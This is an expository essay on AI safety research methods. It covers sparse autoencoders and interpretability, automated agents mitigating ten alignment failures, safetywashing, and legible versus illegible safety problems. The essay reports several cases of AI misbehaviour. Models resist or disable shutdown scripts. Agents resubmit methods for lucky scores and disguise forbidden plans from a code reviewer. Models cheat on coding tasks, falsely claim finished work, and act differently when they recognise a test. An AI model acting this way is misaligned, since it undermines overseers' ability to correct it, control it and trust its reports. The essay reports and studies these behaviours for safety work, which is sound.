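If people can't judge an AI's work, they can try to look inside the AI for signs of trouble. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Many researchers want to rewrite each activation as a short list of readable features, such as "legal terminology" or "a request for something harmful". Readable features might make it much easier to notice that a model is deceiving someone and to find out why. But finding them is only an intermediate goal, because they don't make anyone safer until someone uses them.

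### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpreting a network one unit at a time doesn't work well, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than there are numbers in an activation. Under this hypothesis, each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and only a few features are present at any moment.

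A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to recover these features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version. It takes an activation *x* and computes *m* numbers, z₁ to zₘ, which researchers call latents. None of them is negative. It then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b,

where each *d* is a learned direction and *b* is a fixed offset. There are usually far more latents than numbers in the activation. For one small Google model, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise the average of

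‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no offset. It can rebuild the activation perfectly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 with the first two directions and 0.5 with the third, so training favours the third. Neither loss depends on whether the network uses that direction or whether a person can say what it means.

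Both terms can therefore improve without any gain in safety. The loss is also an average, so a feature that appears in one text in a million hardly affects it. If a model rarely schemes, an SAE could leave out the features involved and still score well.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features. They invented 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, combined about 20 at a time into artificial activations, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four kinds captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones.

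Readability scores can be misleading too. An SAE's average latent could be easy to read even if a few unreadable latents did all the reconstruction, because thousands of others could each detect one particular pair of words.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot because its results were measurable, other people cared about it, and it seemed to suit SAEs.

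The simple alternative was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. A sparse SAE probe does the same with only a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar requests because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

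They trained the probes on 4,046 requests. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to ignore its rules. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 unfamiliar requests came from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

The scores below are the probability that a probe rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

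| Probe | Familiar requests | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | much worse, even on the training data | worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE latents | almost perfect | clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | lower by less than 0.002 | lower by about 0.05 |

The last row suggests that the SAE was discarding relevant information. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

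SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, which worked only because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set didn't. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues before the final test, and removing them probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues then gave SAE research lower priority. The probing result alone would not have persuaded them to do this, but other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for steering models and for removing knowledge from them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes in difficult conditions and found that adding SAEs to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong simple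 method for comparison. Smith and colleagues still thought SAEs were useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said others should keep working on them.

### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed about what the experiment had tested. He thought it tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't a claim about SAEs. He expected that even a perfect SAE, with readable latents and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones.

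Smith and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that they were now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should win. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or their SAEs might have missed the right ones. What counts as harmful intent also depends on the values of whoever labels the requests. A commenter added that the model might represent a concept that is close to harmful intent but not identical. An SAE that found this concept could predict the model's behavior better even if it did worse on people's labels.

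One author answered that developers need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can find it and SAEs can't, whatever the reason. This is a good argument for using linear probes to detect harmful requests, but a weaker one for giving up on SAEs. A linear probe needs labelled examples, and there are thousands of these for harmful requests but no similar collection for secret scheming by superhuman AIs.

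Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where data can't isolate what people want to find. His example is much like ARC's problem of telling an honest reporter from a human simulator. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. A simpler method, deleting gendered words, later turned out to work well on that task too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still expected interpretability to help where simple methods couldn't. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

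### Choosing a practical task

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., December 2025) turns this experience into a general standard. Researchers start with the final goal, that advanced AI goes well, and choose an intermediate goal, or "North Star", that would clearly help achieve it. They then choose a proxy task with a measurable result on existing models and try the simplest methods first.

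Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed a direction in the model's activations from a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to make the model less aware that it was being tested. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 per cent of the time. The North Star is to stop future models from acting differently during tests, and the proxy task is to do the same with a current model. SAEs did no better than the single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the direction might itself have made the model misbehave, but they don't think this explains the result.

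They judge a proxy task by asking whether success would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star. Reconstruction error fails this test. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and new designs kept lowering the error, but nobody could say how low it needed to be for a given purpose.

A task that passes can still become misleading if researchers optimise for it too hard. A lie detector might learn to catch only models that write "I should lie now" in their reasoning. It would do very well on a test full of such cases but miss a model that deceives more carefully. Nanda and colleagues therefore advise regularly looking for ways that success on the task could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the task if it is no longer a good proxy. If no good proxy task exists yet, they would usually wait for more capable models.

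Nanda and colleagues recommend simple methods partly because these are quick to try. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and told that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

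The standard also allows open-ended exploration, within limits. Researchers should start with a topic that is likely to matter under several views of the future, such as real cases of deception, and set a deadline; Nanda's team aims for two weeks. By then they should have found a proxy task that confirms their insight, even if they choose it afterwards. The task can be as simple as predicting how a change to the prompt will affect the model's behaviour. If they haven't found one, they can extend the deadline once, but should then move on.

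Lindsey works differently. One project he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before producing anything testable. He thought it might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks. Nanda and colleagues accept this exception because Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is a lot left to discover.

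One commenter preferred to study models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a future problem. Today's models may reveal a secret if someone forces their answer to begin with "My secret plan is". A future model could recognise the trick, so success on an ordinary model today might be weak evidence about later ones. One author agreed that artificial models are useful for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that exploring them freely would teach people much, because their oddities might not appear in real systems. As with weak-to-strong training, the disagreement is about which stand-in most resembles the future problem.

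### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim of understanding networks completely. He compares practical methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may fail at any time, and nobody will know why. Someone who understands why an alignment method works is more likely to know whether it will work on a very different AI, or at least to get a warning before it fails.

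Gao also argues that progress toward full understanding can be measured. Researchers can replace a network's activations with ones predicted from their explanation, or disable everything outside the circuit, the set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour. They then check whether the network still performs as well. In 2022, a well-known circuit for a simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

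That comparison favours the new method, because Gao's team trained networks to have few connections, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary network. Gao also says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. This leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows that full understanding is far away.

A commenter doubted that full understanding was possible at all. An AI contains a great deal of detail about the world, more than any person could hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changed the answer. If rough explanations are enough, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious approach and the practical one. (ARC avoids part of this difficulty because its explanations only have to be usable by a program.)

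Another commenter defended the aim of full understanding by pointing out that many practical methods train or select against a signal of bad behaviour, which can teach a model to hide the signal. Someone who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct it directly, and it might be harder to hide from them. This seems the best reason to keep pursuing full understanding, although nobody has shown that ambitious methods would keep working under such training or selection.

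Richard Ngo criticised how Nanda and colleagues choose problems. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their theories would change the world, and thought that demanding a plan with results within ten years steers people away from important science. Rohin Shah replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that such work could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo accepted that it might reduce risk, but thought this would involve luck, since work without a principled basis can also do harm.

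*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar argument from the history of the telescope. Venice's glassmakers were already selling spectacles when Galileo used their glass to build a telescope that let the Senate see ships fifty miles away. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. After a reader objected that Galileo was pursuing a major scientific question, Bau agreed that he wasn't recommending idle curiosity. The story also fits the practical view fairly well, because anyone could check the telescope by waiting for the ships to arrive. Researchers had no comparable way to check what SAEs showed them.

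Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and they present fully understanding networks as one bet among several. But they claim that too many people already favour such work. They admit that they can't easily tell how many people are really trying to understand networks completely, so this claim rests mostly on impression.

### Results from 2026

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which combines parts of both approaches. The method uses two modified copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To keep the descriptions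 readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the copies on summaries of text, then penalise them for drifting too far from that starting point. The rebuilt activations capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

They then tested the method on practical problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, sometimes before any plausible clue had appeared in the question. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

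In another test, AI agents had to discover what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. An earlier version of this test was weak because a simple search of the model's training data worked well. Agents using the new descriptions sometimes succeeded without that data, which made the task closer to finding a goal that nobody has documented. They still failed in most attempts, but according to the technology site Noqta (2026), they found the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 3 per cent for other methods.

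The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has read. General themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means, including SAE features. OpenAI has also continued to use SAEs. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses them to investigate the causes of misaligned answers. Both uses fit Google DeepMind's view that SAEs are better for discovery than for detecting something people can already label.

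This evidence supports testing methods on practical tasks more than it supports avoiding complicated ones. The new autoencoders are expensive and complex, but they proved useful in audits. This is consistent with the advice of Nanda and colleagues, who recommend starting with simple methods but accept complex ones that do better.

Practical scores have limits too, because an SAE can do about as well as usual on some tasks without having learned features in the way people assumed. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts were random and either fixed or allowed to change only a little. The ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 at detecting concepts with a few latents, and the partly random ones scored 0.69. At making targeted changes to a model's knowledge, the ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.73. This evidence is limited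 because the rest of each partly random SAE was still trained, and in one version the directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees.

The results also depend on the details of each comparison. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that simple methods steer models better than SAEs do. For classification, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that positive and negative results may not conflict, because the experiments combined information across words in different ways and compared SAEs with different simple methods. A single practical task is therefore a poor basis for a general verdict on SAEs.

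There is less evidence for full understanding. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presents models that researchers had not yet interpreted, even though each has fewer than 1,500 adjustable values. More encouragingly, *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes evidence that language models have a "global workspace", a part of their internal activity that carries what they are actively processing. Other researchers replicated the main finding on an openly available model, Qwen 3.6 27B. A general discovery like this could be useful in many later models, as Gao hopes. But misaligned behaviour that a model has practised enough to do automatically may bypass the workspace, so a monitor that reads only the workspace could miss it.

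## Alignment failures given to automated researchers: choosing problems that can be scored

Interpretability researchers who use practical tasks want measurable results. If a program can do the measuring, AI agents can also do much of the research, because they can try an idea, read the score and try again without waiting for a person to judge the result. By this standard, a good problem is one whose answer a machine can check, since a developer can then make more progress by paying for more agents.

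Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong generalization, which already had a numerical score, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. For *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains language models to reduce a chosen safety failure, such as political bias. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave automated researchers ten failures to mitigate in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. All three projects came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. In the main experiments of the August study, Anthropic was testing its own model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the researcher.

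### Ten failures and one score

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | acquires power covertly, or does harm for a needless advantage |
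| Deception | under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know |

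For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose three to five public benchmarks (sets of test cases with a fixed way of scoring the answers) and a small open model that did badly on them. They ruled out any benchmark on which the model scored above 0.9 out of 1, because that left too little to fix. They also ruled out any on which it scored below 0.05, because the model might have lacked some ability rather than misbehaved.

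The scoring resembles the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments, with a perfect score as the ceiling. If a model's score on a benchmark starts at *b* and ends at *s*, the share of the gap closed is (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*). The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when results are uneven. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the arithmetic mean is 0.57, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.4. If any benchmark score fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

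Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and posted the score on a forum all five could read. Across all the runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

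The unseen benchmarks were a fairly easy test. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may lie because it is under pressure or because it is told to, and that a fix for one kind of lying may not fix the other. They chose unseen benchmarks with the same mechanism as the ones the agents were optimising. Success therefore shows that a fix extends to new situations, but not whether the model has become more honest in general.

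### Protecting the score from the agents

An agent that tries 150 methods has many chances to find one that raises the score without fixing anything. To prevent this, the experimenters hid the test cases and stored the unseen benchmark under a user account that the agents couldn't read. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code for every method before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. A similar check compared the code with the agent's written description.

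The experimenters also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the worst thing the model does. They didn't use these grades to choose between methods in the main experiments, so Petri is a cleaner test than the benchmarks. The retrained models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. Claude models also proposed and policed the fixes, so a blind spot they share could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has published the code, so other groups can repeat the work with different judges.

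A later check of the agents' transcripts found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Some cases involved more than one kind. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 cases supplied a method that Chen and colleagues reported for an alignment failure. They caught the cheating partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and they acknowledge that these agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

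The check on general ability could miss substantial losses. It disqualified a method only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could go undetected. Instruction-following got worse for all ten failures, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. In the reward-hacking case, mathematics fell by 10 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but instruction-following is unlikely to have got worse in all ten cases by chance. A developer might not accept such losses in exchange for a less sycophantic model.

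### One proposal against 150

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for the same benchmarks. All of them had published on at least one of the ten failures. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the experimenters implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

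Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their scores and try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of about 2 points, the one with the highest score would look about 5 points better than it was. Researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

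The most striking figures are for deception, where Anthropic reports that agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed an average of 20 per cent across six people's proposals. On the same page, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal, so one person, without any feedback, closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the gap.

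The case for agents is stronger on cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips that train the model, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

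They also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs, which made no difference compared with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Human ideas may still have been necessary, because agents in both groups had read the same literature and mostly improved on what they found there. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique people published in 2023.

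In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures in about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72 per cent. In its summary, Anthropic describes the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure. But the agent only had to improve the score on this audit, and Chen and colleagues warn that their finding doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

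### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

They chose these ten failures partly because of a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define a bus. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If agents learn from human approval, their remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

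Inferring alignment from test results is one of these dangerous tasks. Developers can directly test how well a model does mathematics, but not whether a powerful AI will do something catastrophic. They have to rely on honesty tests, probes of the network and experiments with weaker models, then judge how much they can learn from each result about the AI they care about.

Researchers also have to combine the results of different tests. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but they can all miss it as often as one time in ten if they share a flaw, such as the model being able to recognise tests. Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make combining results harder, because copies of one model share training data and ways of thinking, and can produce more evidence than anyone can read.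 Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name.

Other sciences have had time to correct bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not have that time, because a developer that wrongly concludes an AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

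The first version of the ten-failure study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether its fixes work. The later version is more careful. It contrasts benchmarks fixed in advance with open-ended human judgement, and its title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The change is justified because the benchmarks also depended on fallible human judgement. People read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each benchmark and judged whether it measured the failure. After the agents finish, someone must still judge whether a model that lies less on these benchmarks will lie less in use.

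A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared this to aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers had many measures of whether the automation met its specification, but outside researchers had to point out that pilots could be confused about which mode it was in. More engineers, or more agents, would have kept improving the existing measures, which didn't cover that confusion.

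### Which research is easiest to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, ranks kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate them. The easiest kind has a number that goes up when the work succeeds, as in the ten-failure study. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, but people have a good record of judging it by experiment. Conceptual research is the hardest because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and alignment researchers still disagree about which of their ideas are good. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as proofs.

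Carlsmith wants to automate experimental research first, then use the extra labour to get better at evaluating research that is harder to check, for example by studying how training generalises or how to detect scheming. He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. People trust a colleague's research partly because they have reason to think she was trying to get it right. They have less evidence that an AI is trying to get it right, so they need to be better at judging the work itself.

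His plan partly answers the complaint from researchers who want to start with the hardest part of alignment, since it treats measurable problems as a way of reaching the others. But it depends on the experimental work producing better evaluation methods in time, and Chen and colleagues give a reason to worry that it won't. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days, and an agent can't try hundreds of ideas if each test takes that long. Capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, could then pull ahead.

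### Does the score rise with general ability?

A safety score can go up without any safety research, because models have become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this in *Safetywashing*. They collected the results of 26 chat models, the strongest being Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on twelve benchmarks of general ability. They put the results on a common scale and found the weighted combination of the twelve on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

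They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. For *n* models without ties, if *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90 per cent. Identical rankings give 100 per cent and opposite rankings give −100 per cent.

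In the table, a higher score on each benchmark means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models were less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | difficult science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
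| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the benchmarks in the top four rows look much like further tests of capability. Ren and colleagues found the same for about half the safety benchmarks they examined. They call presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety "safetywashing".

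The choice of formula can determine how closely a calibration score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. They differ because the Brier score adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the calibration error, where *p* is the chance of being right. If two perfectly calibrated models are right 90 per cent and 60 per cent of the time, neither has any calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

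Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems that correlate closely with general capabilities to ordinary AI progress, and to work on those that will remain. This is sensible if the benchmark captures the whole problem. But GPQA measures whether a model can answer hard science questions, and a high correlation with capabilities on it doesn't show that people will be able to supervise a model that knows more than they do. The correlation test also can't assess a failure that no current model exhibits. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a counterproductive guide to choosing problems, because verbal arguments predicted the correlations badly. That is a good reason to distrust such arguments about benchmarks, but a weaker reason to dismiss arguments about superhuman AI, which were not meant to predict how chatbots would rank in 2024.

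The automated study does well on this test in one respect, because greater capability can't explain its gains. Each method started from the same model and couldn't copy a stronger one, and general ability mostly stayed level or fell. This doesn't settle whether larger models would have outgrown the ten failures anyway, but the 2024 results showed no sign of that for sycophancy or for behaviour in MACHIAVELLI, which the agents' power-seeking benchmarks also used.

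Those correlations come from models that are now old, and Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation as training methods change. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that benchmarks have to be chosen again for each model, because the tasks get easier for more capable ones. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites developers' own figures for much stronger models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Results for single models can't replace a correlation across many, but they show that capability alone hadn't removed this kind of dishonesty.

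### Problems that leaders can't see

A problem that has a benchmark is easy to explain to a company's leaders. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, considers this a reason not to work on it. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI until such a problem appears to be solved. But they may well deploy one while an illegible problem is still open, because they don't know about it or don't understand it. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

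Suppose the visible problem will take ten years to solve and the hidden one twelve, and companies deploy their AI as soon as the visible one is solved. They will deploy it two years too early. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in six years, companies will deploy the AI six years too early. On this argument, making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

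His examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists or say they want humanity to go extinct. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists problems that he thinks many important people still can't see, such as whether AIs will be competent at philosophy and whether AIs that coordinate very well will concentrate wealth and power. He doubts that even the greatest plausible effort could make all of these problems clear to those people, but hopes future AI advisers might help.

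According to Dai, Paul Christiano had already answered a version of this argument by saying that researchers may need to solve a visible problem, such as aligning current models, to gain the knowledge and skills for a less visible one, such as aligning much stronger models. Dai would ask him whether there are still less visible problems that would be better to work on. Other critics in the discussion of the post distrusted any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the case against speeding up AI capabilities seemed very similar, and asked whether they distrusted that too. One commenter answered that capabilities research builds the dangerous thing directly.

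Another participant thought the idea wasn't new, since Buck Shlegeris had described in a 2023 talk choosing problems that AI companies weren't yet working on but would later need solved. If so, the two sides may agree on the principle but disagree about which problems will become obvious without help. Dai doubts the philosophical ones will, while many researchers who work on current systems expect AI's failures to become clearer to everyone as it grows more powerful.

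The most damaging objection is to what a commenter called the halt assumption, that leaders will wait before deploying. The commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that the argument still holds if "legible problems" is changed to "problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment". The argument then holds, but it is much harder to tell which problems it covers.

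The models of 2026 give the objection some support. Claude Opus 4.8 was released with 28 per cent of the gap still to close on an audit of ten failures that any executive could understand. Developers had documented cheating by Opus 4.7 and false claims by GPT-5.5. Visible failures of this size evidently don't keep a model off the market, so reducing them probably does little to bring deployment forward. But these failures are fairly mild, and leaders might still delay a release over one they considered catastrophic. Dai's argument would then apply mainly to severe visible failures, which are also the ones most people would least like researchers to ignore.

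Chen and colleagues suggest two projects that Dai might favour. One would train a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI will have, using the record of earlier generations. The other would build a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. These projects would reveal problems before they became common, but they wouldn't help much with competence at philosophy, because people who disagree about the right answer to a moral question would also disagree about which examples count as failures.
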